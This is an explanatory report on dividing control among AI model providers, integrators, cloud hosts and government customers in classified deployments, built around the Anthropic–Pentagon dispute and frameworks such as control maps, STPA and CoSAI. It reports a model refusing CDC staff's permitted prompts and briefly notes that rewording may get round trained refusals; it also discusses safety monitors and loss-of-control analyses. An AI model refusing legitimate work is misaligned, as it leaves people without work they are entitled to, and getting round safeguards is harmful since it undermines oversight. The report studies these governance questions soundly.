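# Dividing control among model providers, integrators and government customers in sensitive AI deployments

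## The organisations involved and the three decisions they divide

When a government wants an AI model to work on secret data, it usually buys one from a company that also sells to the public. That company trains the model, other companies connect it to the government's protected computers, and officials decide whether the system may run there and what their staff may do with it. Each organisation controls part of the deployment, so they have to settle who decides what and who is responsible when something goes wrong. The best-documented cases come from the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

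The models are large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and respond in text to a written request, known as a prompt. When connected to other software, they can also take actions, such as searching a database or writing and running code.

These deployments usually involve four parties. The *model provider* trains and supplies the model. The *integrator* builds the model into a working system and connects it to the customer's data and tools. The *cloud host* runs the accredited computers that hold the model and the data. The *government customer* buys and uses the system. One company can fill several of these roles. Amazon, for example, is a host through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and also a model provider. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) lists two of Amazon's own models alongside an outside company's in a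 service for secret data.

Anthropic and Palantir announced an arrangement on 7 November 2024 in which different organisations filled each role. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, was the provider. Palantir, an American company whose software combines data from across an organisation, was the integrator and offered Claude 3 and 3.5 inside its AI Platform (AIP). AWS was the host, and the customers were US defence and intelligence agencies. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model to operate inside classified systems.

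Anthropic had a practical reason to work through other companies. Palantir and AWS were among the few accredited to handle secret data. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) also pointed to the advantage of firms that had already mastered the government's contracting rules. Anthropic did not reach its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office until 2025, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

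### One request, from the screen to the model and back

Suppose an analyst asks Palantir's platform which of last month's reports mention a certain cargo ship, and whether they agree about its route. The model wasn't trained on those reports, so the platform has to fetch them. It checks which reports the analyst may open, collects the relevant text, and puts it into a single prompt with the question and any standing instructions from the system's builders. It also keeps a record for auditors. Palantir advertises connecting language models to a customer's existing data as a main benefit of AIP, and this is the core of any integrator's work. Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*, which covers the product in general and not the secret version specifically, lists access controls, encryption and auditing among the product's functions.

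The platform then sends the prompt to a model, and Palantir says only models already enabled for that customer can receive it. In the 2024 arrangement, the prompt went to Amazon SageMaker, an AWS service for running models. AWS supplied the data centre and machines, in a part of its cloud that it says is designed for the Pentagon's security requirements. Claude produced its answer on those machines, a fragment at a time.

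Anthropic takes no part in any of this. In Anthropic's later lawsuit against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the company's role in these deployments ends with providing the model, and that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic influences the answer about the ship only through the way it trained the model.

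The answer returns along the same path to Palantir's platform, and the analyst decides whether to believe it, open the reports or pass it on. The 2024 announcement promised to help officials make better-informed decisions when time is short, "while preserving their decision-making authorities". How far officials keep that authority depends on which tools the integrator has connected to the model. Anthropic's complaint also describes configurations in which Claude retrieves information, runs code and works with outside services with little further input from the user, so the system can act before anyone has read an answer.

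### Classified networks, Impact Levels and authorisation

The government keeps classified networks separate from the public internet and opens them only to people with the right clearance. The Pentagon's main network for secret information is SIPRNet. The Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA) *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) requires a company that hosts secret data in a commercial cloud to dedicate the whole infrastructure to that purpose, although DISA expects it to be a close copy of the company's ordinary cloud. Users reach the secret cloud through private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits. Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025) reported that AWS opened its first secret region in 2017 and a second in 2025, and that it runs two top-secret regions.

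Impact Levels are the Pentagon's grades for the data that a cloud may hold. They combine the sensitivity of the information with the harm that would follow if somebody leaked it, corrupted it or made it unavailable. DISA's guide has four of them, with gaps in the numbering:

- Level 2 covers public information and unclassified information of low sensitivity.
- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which a law or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect.
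- Level 5 covers controlled information that needs stronger protection, together with the unclassified data of national security systems.
- Level 6 covers classified information up to secret.

The guide contains no Level 7. Work above secret falls outside it and follows other policies, and the intelligence community offers its own approved clouds for that work. An earlier edition had a section called "Beyond Level 6", but DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016) records that the agency removed it to avoid confusion and possible inaccuracy. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI at Levels 6 and 7, but did not define Level 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described it as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". Readers can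 take the term to mean little more than something above secret.

The Pentagon requires two authorisations before one of its bodies can use a cloud service. DISA first assesses the service and grants it a provisional authorisation, which covers that service and not the company. The "mission owner", DISA's term for the body that wants to use the service, then has its own authorising official consider the risk to its information and accept that risk in an authorisation to operate. *Authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, includes a senior official's explicit acceptance of risk in its definition. AWS tells defence customers that reusing its provisional authorisation saves them time, but they still have to assess and authorise what they build on top. An application that one company runs on another's cloud inherits security measures from that cloud, but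 under DISA's rules it also needs its own provisional authorisation.

All of this concerns security. An official can be satisfied that the data about the ship will not leak without having an opinion on whether Claude reads shipping reports well enough to justify boarding a vessel.

### The three decisions

The parties divide three main decisions: who supplies the model and on what terms, who connects it securely to classified data, and who approves its use.

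Supply is a bargain between the provider and a buyer, which may be the government or an integrator that sells the finished system to the government. If the buyer is an integrator, the provider's terms reach the Pentagon through the integrator's contract. Those terms include a *usage policy*, the provider's written rules on what its model may be used for. Anthropic's ordinary policy forbids, among other things, designing weapons and surveilling people without their consent. The company relaxed it for government customers, and by January 2026 the version for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits over which Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out that winter.

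The provider also supplies a *safety stack*, the model's technical safeguards. The provider trains the model itself to refuse certain requests. Unlike a usage policy, which binds only the people who have agreed to it, these refusals apply whatever the contract provides. Other safeguards run alongside the model and flag or block activity that looks harmful. The stack can differ between customers. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for national security agencies, comes with a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that it cannot intervene and that Anthropic cannot read the scores.

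Connecting the model securely is mostly engineering work. The integrator and the cloud host decide how the model reaches the data, which users can query it and which tools it can use. An authorising official accepts the remaining risk. In the ship example, these choices determine whether Claude can read one folder of reports or the whole archive.

The government customer decides which uses of the model to approve. This covers general permissions, such as letting analysts use the model to sort reports, and specific ones, such as acting on a particular answer.

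In practice the three decisions overlap, even though each nominally belongs to one group, and most of the difficulty in dividing control comes from these overlaps. A usage policy is a term of supply, but its purpose is to limit use. An integrator that gives the model a new tool makes an engineering change, but may also create a use that no official has considered.

### Four offices inside the government customer

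"The government" is not one decision-maker either. At least four kinds of office are involved, and people outside often confuse them.

The contracting office chooses the supplier, negotiates the price and terms, and signs the contract. The authorising official accepts the security risk of running the system but has no say over the price. A policy office writes the rules on what the whole department may do with AI. The commander, or the head of the operation in a civilian agency, decides whether to use the system for a particular task and what to do with the result.

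In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon's procurement office to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Such a clause lets the government use a model for everything the law permits, without further limits from the provider. Hegseth set the policy, and the contracting staff had to write it into agreements. Officials do not always divide the work this way. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spent that winter trading draft contract language with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

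Public statements make it even harder to tell the offices apart, because the press can report a decision by any of them as "the Pentagon approved it". The court order describes several such approvals for Anthropic before 2026. The Pentagon's security agency gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, authorised Claude for data up to Level 5. A month later the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. These decisions concerned the company's trustworthiness, the security of a service and the spending of money. None of them established which tasks Claude could do well enough for an analyst to use it. Coverage of the May 2026 announcement is also easy to misread. Breaking Defense described the eight companies' AI as approved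 for classified networks, but it also cited a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no date for when the models would be available there.

A commander's approval can also involve more or less scrutiny than it seems to. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that human supervision is present if AI helps identify targets and people then decide which to strike. He treats how thoroughly those people check the list of targets as a separate question.

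### Why ordinary software raises the problem less sharply

For decades, governments have bought commercial software under licences that restrict its use and from suppliers that keep some control over it. Control over language models is harder to divide, for technical reasons.

Unlike a database, a language model may refuse a query because of its subject. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The refusals reflected the provider's view of what the public should be able to ask, not bad faith by anyone involved. A provider can adjust what its model refuses, and Anthropic's complaint describes Claude Gov as less prone to refuse. But the provider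 controls that adjustment, so a customer that wants different refusals has to negotiate for them.

A model's behaviour also comes from training rather than from rules written by programmers. Buyers cannot check it by reading the code, and the same prompt can produce different answers, so they have to learn what the model does by testing it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new Claude model on prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier baselines, but they learn only about the uses they thought to test. The provider also cannot correct a fault with a small patch, as it could in ordinary software. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, changing a Claude model means training a new one to replace it.

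Someone who buys a program for scheduling aircraft maintenance has more or less approved its use by buying it. Buying a language model settles far less, because one model can do so many things. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis and modelling and simulation among American agencies' existing uses of Claude, and the same model can proofread a memo. Permission therefore has to be given for particular uses, which are hard to define. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that whole armies of lawyers are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". Even with an agreed definition, the provider may not know whether a given deployment meets it. A model that sorts reports and picks out people of interest could be doing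 office work or the early stages of targeting, depending on what somebody else does with the list.

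## Mapping who controls what

Contracts, network diagrams and security paperwork each record part of the division of control in a deployment, and some of it exists only in the habits of the people involved. A *control map* puts all of this in one table. Each row is a *control point*, a decision or action that somebody can permit, perform or block, such as giving the model a new tool. Responsibility matrices, which assign duties, contain some of the same information, but a control map also records who could act without permission and who would notice.

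### Drawing the map

The first step is to list the organisations and the contracts between them. The government needs several entries, because a commander and a contracting officer hold different powers. The contracts are also easy to get wrong. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the companies supplying the Pentagon's platforms had agreed to the usage policy containing Anthropic's two limits. Someone who assumed the limits were in a direct agreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon could have looked in the wrong document.

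The second step is to list the control points in the order they arise. Before delivery, the provider trains the model, shapes its refusals and writes the usage policy. The integrator and the host then install it, choose which data and tools it can reach, and open accounts for users. Officials authorise the system and approve kinds of use. Once it is running, people act on its answers, investigate its mistakes and change its instructions, and eventually somebody suspends or replaces it. Each row should name a single action narrow enough for the parties to agree on who does it, such as "changing the score at which a classifier blocks a prompt", rather than something like "safety", which is too broad to assign to one party.

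A map of who controls what can easily omit the power to stop or narrow a system. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how a generic AI developer governs the models it uses internally, using companies' published safety frameworks and the law. They found a named holder for the power to expand a deployment but none for the power to contract it. The published documents also didn't name anyone to pause or restrict a system, report incidents, maintain the access policy or assess catastrophic risk. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have assigned these jobs privately. A government can avoid the same gap by adding a row for who can stop each activity next to the row for who can start it.

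The third step is to ask four questions at every control point:

- Right: who may decide, under a contract, a law or an official's authority?
- Ability: who technically can act?
- Sight: who can see what happens, either at the time or in the records?
- Answerability: who has to explain the result and bear the consequences?

This four-way test is this report's own, but it combines ideas from several sources. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier legal work to argue that accountability makes sense only where the same organisation has both knowledge and control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has a framework for assigning responsibility in AI supply chains by transparency, incentives, efficacy and accountability. The test also follows safety engineers, who distinguish the actions a controller takes from the feedback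 it receives, in separating what an organisation can do from what it can see.

An answer may name several organisations or none, and it should include the evidence, such as a contract clause or a network setting. If two parties answer the same row differently, they have found a disagreement while there is still time to settle it.

### One row: installing a new model version

The court order on Anthropic's lawsuit contains enough detail to fill in most of a row.

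| Control point | Right | Ability | Sight | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a new version of Claude on a Pentagon system | Anthropic decides whether to offer it; the Pentagon decides whether to approve it | Anthropic trains and supplies it; the Pentagon or its contractors install it | The Pentagon and the cloud companies see the test results; Anthropic sees the feedback they send | The authorising official, for the security risk; the contracts would have to settle who answers for poor results |

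The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests that come before approval, and only responds to feedback and requests. Once the model is in place, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic has no technical means of withdrawing a deployed version, so the Pentagon can keep using it and decline the new one. But the Pentagon can't produce a better version itself, and Anthropic can withhold the next one.

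Separating the columns also clarifies what the parties were arguing about in 2026. Emil Michael wrote in a March memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim about ability after installation. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic with the integrity of its models. Trust matters most during training, an earlier control point where Anthropic can act and the Pentagon sees very little. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the training row would look much the same for another provider.

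### Two warning signs

A finished map may show a right held by a party that cannot enforce it. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon is an example. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called it a purely contractual limit, which the company could not enforce by technical means. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a related case, likewise states that the company can influence how its models operate for the Pentagon only before deployment.

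Such a right still has some value. Most contract terms work without technical enforcement because each side expects to pay for a breach. But somebody has to notice the breach, and Anthropic can neither see nor block prohibited uses. Its ban on mass surveillance of Americans therefore depends on the Pentagon complying or on somebody with access reporting a violation.

A written ban on a use and an exception granted by telephone belong in different rows. In his memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denies ever saying that it wanted an approval role, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it sought operational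 restrictions beyond the usage policy. Whichever account is right, the parties agree on a written ban once, before deployment, whereas a telephone exception would create a new control point during an operation. Anthropic would hold a right at that point but still have no ability to stop anything.

In the other pattern, a party is held responsible for risks it cannot see. Reed and colleagues, writing about British and European regulation, observe that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while users understand the use but may know nothing about the failures. They give three reasons why this knowledge isn't shared. Companies keep it confidential, some never realise that they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when several companies' technologies are combined.

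A commander who orders sailors to board a ship is responsible for that decision. If Claude tends to confuse vessels with similar names, Anthropic or the Pentagon's testers may have seen it do so, but the commander may not know. The reverse happens when critics hold a provider responsible for an operation whose prompts it cannot read. The parties can correct either situation by giving information to whoever is responsible for the result, or by shifting some of the responsibility to whoever has the information. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible and give the other companies a share based on their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

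### Tracing how a gap leads to harm

A control map shows who controls what at one moment. Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to work out how an arrangement could fail. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed the method, which was first applied in fields such as aviation and energy. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

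The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of the controllers, which may be people, organisations or software, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. Next they look for control actions that would be dangerous if a controller omitted them, took them unnecessarily, mistimed them, continued them for too long or stopped them too soon. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these errors.

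In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted the method to AI supply chains. Their diagrams covered data collection, model development and use, not just the model. They studied three systems: a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and an image generator for storyboards. Missing feedback between teams was a common cause of problems. For example, model developers often worked with data collected by another group and had no way to report problems back to it. Retraining, updates and wider use could also outpace the safeguards. The direction of control could change too, because if a hospital requires doctors to use the sepsis warning, the software constrains them when it was meant to advise them.

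The closest case to a government deployment is in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), which applies STPA to a tool that helps a Dutch city's caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. An outside contractor, Bizzomate, built the tool. It follows rules written from the law and is not a trained model, but control is still divided between a public body and a supplier. Incident reports go to the contractor, the city files change requests, and the contractor corrects the software.

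The city's assessment recorded that nobody tracked error rates. De Troya and colleagues inferred from the diagram that, as a result, staff might resolve each complaint separately and never see that several had the same cause. Nobody would then file a change request, so the contractor would leave the fault in place and more people could wrongly lose benefits. De Troya and colleagues did not observe such a failure or interview the tool's developers.

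The same feedback loop exists with Claude, but Anthropic has fewer other ways to learn of mistakes if it fails. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it learns of a recurring mistake only if analysts report it and somebody passes the report on. If the complaints stop at the integrator, Anthropic may train the next version without knowing about them.

An STPA diagram can easily leave out the link between an agency and its model provider. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) analyses an invented intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' messages for bomb threats. Human overseers can push updates to the agent, and no outside company supplies the model. An agency using Claude, by contrast, would have to ask Anthropic to train a replacement.

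Carlucci and colleagues point out that analysts using the same documents can also draw different diagrams, so the provider, the integrator and the government have good reason to draw theirs together. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which examines what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns that the more detailed the model of a system is, the more likely people are to assume the system is safe because it passed an analysis.

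### Wei and Shu's proposal for state control

Peng Wei, of Southwest University in China, and Wesley Shu, of the Institute of Energetic Paradigm, go beyond describing who holds control and propose who should. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, take the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as their starting point. They argue that a state should own everything around a commercial model and treat the model itself as a replaceable part. Their aim is "decision sovereignty", the capacity of a state or its military to keep authoritative control over six elements:

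- Policy: which kinds of output may inform which operational actions.
- Routing: which model handles a task, what happens if it fails, and who reviews the result.
- Version: when to adopt, keep, reverse or replace a model.
- Constraint: what the system refuses, which uses are out of bounds, and when a case goes to a higher level of review.
- Audit: the logs and records that let people reconstruct what happened.
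- Action: final approval of a recommendation, especially where it involves lethal force or coercion.

They consider a "human in the loop" too weak a standard, because a person may approve every action and still have little control if a supplier has chosen which options appear on the screen.

Wei and Shu describe five ways in which a supplier can shape a military's decisions without formal authority over it. "Policy injection" means the supplier builds restrictions into the model or its terms of service. "Version drift" occurs when the supplier changes the model or its safeguards, which changes the model's recommendations. "Withdrawal leverage" is the power to suspend, delay or reprice access, which affects negotiations even if the supplier never uses it. "Audit asymmetry" means the customer relies on the supplier's documents to work out why a model refused a request or changed an answer.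 "Normative drift through convenience" happens without anyone deciding on it, as staff and buyers gradually adapt their expectations to what the dominant model does.

None of this depends on bad intentions. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the related appeal, likewise argues that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or condition access is a risk even if the vendor has no wish to sabotage anything. The size of the risk depends on how the model is supplied. Anthropic can't alter an installed copy of Claude, so version drift can occur at the Pentagon only when officials approve a replacement. Anthropic's leverage comes mainly from the versions it hasn't yet delivered.

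The proposed design has six layers, illustrated here with the cargo ship example. An input layer labels each report with its origin, reliability and uncertainty. One or more commercial models then summarise the reports in the analytical layer. A state-controlled orchestration layer chooses between the models, checks their confidence, switches to a fallback if necessary and converts the answers into a common format. A constraint and review layer applies the state's own rules and sends some cases to people. The authorisation layer prevents anyone from boarding the ship based only on a model's output. An audit and rollback layer records the prompt, model, version, human interventions and outcome, and allows a quick return to an earlier state.

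Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification, and governments could start doing this immediately. A system fails this test if nothing can take over its work, even if it shuts down safely.

The design doesn't give integrators a separate role, though. In the 2024 arrangement, Palantir's platform did some of the work that the design assigns to the state. A government that bought its orchestration layer from such a company might be unable to replace the integrator, even if it could replace the model.

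Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and do not test it. They publish no performance data and withhold the design's internal methods as trade secrets. They leave measuring how well a system survives a change of model, among other tasks, to later research, so their claim that replaceable models preserve state control is plausible but has no experimental support.

### Refusals in the weights and the provider's knowledge

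Constraint would be the hardest element for a state to own. Wei and Shu include "refusal logic" in it, but trained refusals are fixed in a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A layer around the model can add a restriction by blocking an answer before it reaches the analyst, but it has no equivalent way to remove one, because when the model refuses, the layer has no answer to pass on. Different instructions may get round some refusals, but not reliably, and sending the question to another model helps only if that model accepts it and does the work well enough.

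Changing what a model refuses has required the provider's help, as it did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic also trains Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial version may refuse.

A control map therefore needs at least two rows for constraints, one for adding them and one for removing them. The state can hold both the right and the ability to add restrictions. It can negotiate a right to have a trained refusal removed, but the provider keeps the ability to remove it, so the state can't enforce that right alone. Wei and Shu recommend that a military not keep its red lines solely in a vendor's prompts or hidden safety layers. This would preserve the state's own limits when it changes models, but it would not free the state from the supplier's limits. To remove those, the state would have to train its own model or have both the permission and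 the skill to retrain someone else's.

The scheme also gives little weight to the provider's knowledge of how its model fails. Wei and Shu approve of vendor documentation and of testing before deployment, but in their threat model they treat the provider mainly as a source of unwanted limits and missing information. None of the six layers includes a way for the provider to raise warnings.

The 2026 negotiations show why such a route would be useful, and why a customer might distrust it. Dario Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for surveillance could collect more information about Americans than the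 user intended. The Pentagon could test both claims, but it could not test Anthropic's other argument, that the limits reflected deeply held values. An official who heard both arguments together could reasonably wonder whether a technical warning was also a bargaining position.

Making models easy to replace could widen this gap in knowledge. Each new model fails in unfamiliar ways, and converting every answer into a common format may hide the oddities that would have alerted an experienced analyst.

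A provider can share what it knows about a model with the people who rely on it without having a veto over its use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act handles this. A company that repurposes someone else's general-purpose system for high-risk use takes over the provider's legal duties, and the original provider must help it comply. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The Act doesn't govern the Pentagon's purchases, but a contract could apply the same principle by requiring the provider to disclose known failures while leaving the decision on use to the government.

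## Responsibility matrices and rules for allocating control

A control map shows who can act at each point in a deployment, but the parties also need to agree on who is required to act. They usually record this in a *responsibility matrix*, a table that assigns each duty to one organisation or divides it between several. Cloud companies have published such tables for years, and most of the newer AI tables build on them.

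### The cloud industry's shared responsibility model

A company that moves its software from its own machine room to a rented cloud hands over part of the security work and keeps the rest. The industry calls this division the *shared responsibility model*. The host always protects the buildings, the machines and the physical network. The customer always decides what data to put in and who may have an account. The line between them moves according to how much of the service the customer buys:

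- With *infrastructure as a service*, the customer rents computing power and storage, then installs and secures the operating system and everything that runs on it.
- With *platform as a service*, the host also runs the operating system and the tools for building software. The customer secures the application it builds.
- With *software as a service*, the customer rents a finished application and looks after its own settings, accounts and data.

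One company's service often runs on another's. Procore sells software to US agencies and their contractors, and its *Shared Responsibility Model* describes a chain from AWS to Procore to the agency. Procore runs its product on AWS's government cloud and inherits AWS's security controls for the infrastructure instead of building its own. The agency still has to authorise its users, set up their multi-factor login, enforce its rules for mobile devices and audit its accounts. Microsoft likewise warns defence contractors that using a cloud service doesn't mean all their security responsibilities are covered.

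AI adds duties that the cloud shared-responsibility model doesn't cover, such as testing a model's outputs. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, extends that framework by comparing the AI provider to a car manufacturer, the reselling platform to a dealership, and the customer to a driver. The comparison explains why a customer can be at fault even when the provider has built the model well. It fits classified work less well because a manufacturer can recall a faulty car and inspect a crashed one, while Anthropic can't recall or inspect a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems.

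### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that works under the standards organisation OASIS Open. On 26 May 2026 its governing board approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which divides an AI system into five layers. The top layer, business and usage, covers the organisation's purposes, rules and legal duties. The other four, from top to bottom, are information, the application, the platform and the model provider.

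CoSAI then defines eight roles:

- The *model provider* trains and tests the model, documents its limits and discloses its vulnerabilities.
- *AI model serving* covers whoever runs the model. They secure the interface that receives prompts, check that nobody has tampered with the model when it loads, and monitor what comes out.
- The *AI platform provider* supplies the computers, the encryption and the tools for managing identities.
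- The *agentic platform provider* supplies the software that lets a model plan and use tools, together with the limits on those tools.
- The *application developer* builds the model into a product, filters inputs and outputs, and controls user access.
- The *data provider* supplies data for training or for use, and tracks its origin and classification.
- *AI system users* follow the rules on use and report anything odd.
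- *AI system governance* means the risk officers, compliance teams and boards who set the acceptable risk, plan for incidents and check that the controls work.

One organisation can hold several roles and divide them among its offices. In the 2024 arrangement, Palantir would be the application developer and probably the agentic platform provider. The government would fill the last three roles, possibly through different offices. For example, the office that owns the shipping reports may have no connection with the analysts who query them. CoSAI's separation of serving from training also suits classified work, since Anthropic trains Claude but does not run it for the Pentagon.

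The framework's main matrix shows the five layers under each of four *operating models*, which are AI versions of the cloud services above. AI-SaaS is a finished application, such as ChatGPT, and AI-PaaS is a managed platform, such as Amazon Bedrock. Agent-PaaS is a platform for building AI agents. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), customers run the AI themselves on rented machines. "Seller" here means whoever sells the service, who may not be the company that trained the model. The row for the platform layer is below.

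| Platform layer | AI-SaaS | AI-PaaS | Agent-PaaS | IaaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Picks a model, if there is a choice, and sets usage limits | Picks a model and decides on further training and integration | Also sets the agents' boundaries, tools and override rules | Runs the operating system, the model, the guardrails and the monitoring |
| Seller | Runs the model, the computers and the guardrails | Supplies a model catalogue, computers and basic guardrails | Also supplies the orchestration engine, tool connectors and override mechanism | Supplies computers, storage and networking |

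Responsibility for guardrails, the filters and limits around a model, shifts from the seller in the table's leftmost column to the customer in the rightmost. A customer that chooses the last column to gain control therefore also has to build the guardrails. Responsibility for the refusals trained into the model doesn't shift, and CoSAI's separate table on prompts leaves built-in guardrails with the model provider under every operating model.

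A deployment can fit two columns. CoSAI lists a model that customers deploy themselves on Amazon SageMaker, the service that ran Claude in 2024, as an example of infrastructure, so the right-hand column seems to apply between AWS and Palantir. But the government bought a working platform from Palantir, which looks much more like the left-hand column. CoSAI expects such mixtures and suggests choosing the operating model for each component. The parties also need a separate matrix at each contract boundary. Otherwise, the government may assume that Palantir has supplied a guardrail while Palantir assumes that AWS has.

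The summary version of the matrix is less reliable than the detailed tables. It labels the seller's side "provider-managed" in all twenty cells, even where it labels the customer's side "customer-owned", which CoSAI defines to mean that the provider offers no default controls. The detailed tables are therefore a better starting point for anyone copying the framework into a contract.

### Three other schemes

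The *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, starts from a list of security measures, whereas CoSAI starts from the parts of a system. The matrix defines five roles: model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider, cloud service provider and AI customer. According to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), the current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, and 13 of those objectives are in a domain for protecting models. A column records who owns each control. According to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, some controls belong to a single role, such as the model provider, and others are shared by several roles.

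The orchestrated service provider, which supplies the layer that integrates and governs models, comes closest to an integrator like Palantir. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026), such a company should give its customers a matrix separating its duties from theirs and keep a register linking each client contract to the subcontracts and tools used to fulfil it. An official could use that register to see which supplier is responsible for a particular promise.

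Bregkou also found that 85 of the matrix's 247 controls have no counterpart in the EU's AI Act and 110 have none in NIST's guidance on AI risk. Bregkou expected this, since both leave the security of data centres and networks to other rules. The figures don't count the Act's requirements that the matrix leaves out, so a company can't use them to measure its legal compliance.

BSA, the software industry's trade association, offers lawmakers a simpler scheme in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*. It divides companies into developers, who create models or systems; integrators, who build models into applications; and deployers, who use the result. It has no separate role for the cloud host.

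FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, divides responsibility in the most detail. A provider publishes a *customer responsibility matrix* that lists each required security control. *Release of Cloud.gov Pages Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2022) describes one from Cloud.gov, a hosting platform run by the government. That matrix assigns each control to Cloud.gov, the customer or both, and shows whether the customer can inherit it fully or partially.

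Small errors in a responsibility matrix matter. In *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2021), Cloud.gov corrected the inheritance entry for an account-management control on logging out inactive users from "Partial" to "No". A customer relying on the old entry could have believed that the platform handled part of a task that was entirely the customer's responsibility.

The agency must then resolve any remaining ambiguity. FedRAMP's *The Shared Responsibility Model* requires the agency's security plan to show each control it has selected as either implemented by the agency or inherited from the provider. An independent assessor checks the provider's evidence, though the provider hires the assessor. FedRAMP does not judge whether a service is "secure enough", and its strongest sanction is to revoke the certification, so the agency decides whether to operate the service. FedRAMP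 (2026) launched consolidated rules on 24 June, but the programme covers unclassified systems, so a secret deployment also needs the Pentagon's own process.

The four schemes use different names for the parties to a government deployment:

| Party | CoSAI | Cloud Security Alliance | BSA | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model provider | Model provider | Developer | No separate role |
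| Integrator | Application developer, agentic platform provider | Orchestrated service provider, application provider | Integrator | Cloud service provider, if it sells a cloud service |
| Cloud host | AI platform provider, AI model serving | Cloud service provider | No separate role | Cloud service provider |
| Government customer | Users, governance, often data provider | AI customer | Deployer | Agency |

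None of these schemes separates the contracting office, the authorising official and the commander, so a government that adopts one has to make that division itself.

### RACI and the single accountable party

Many matrices fill their cells with the terms of a *RACI chart*, a tool from project management. Each row is a task and each column a party. The *responsible* party does the work. The *accountable* party answers for the result and has to make sure that the work happens. Others are *consulted* before a decision or *informed* after it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* uses RACI for AI security duties. CoSAI keeps the first two terms and replaces the others with "support" and "not involved", as in these four rows:

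| Component | Model provider | Cloud or platform provider | Agentic provider | Application developer | Customer organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins and data connections | Support | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
| Identity and access management | Not involved | Responsible | Support | Support | Accountable |
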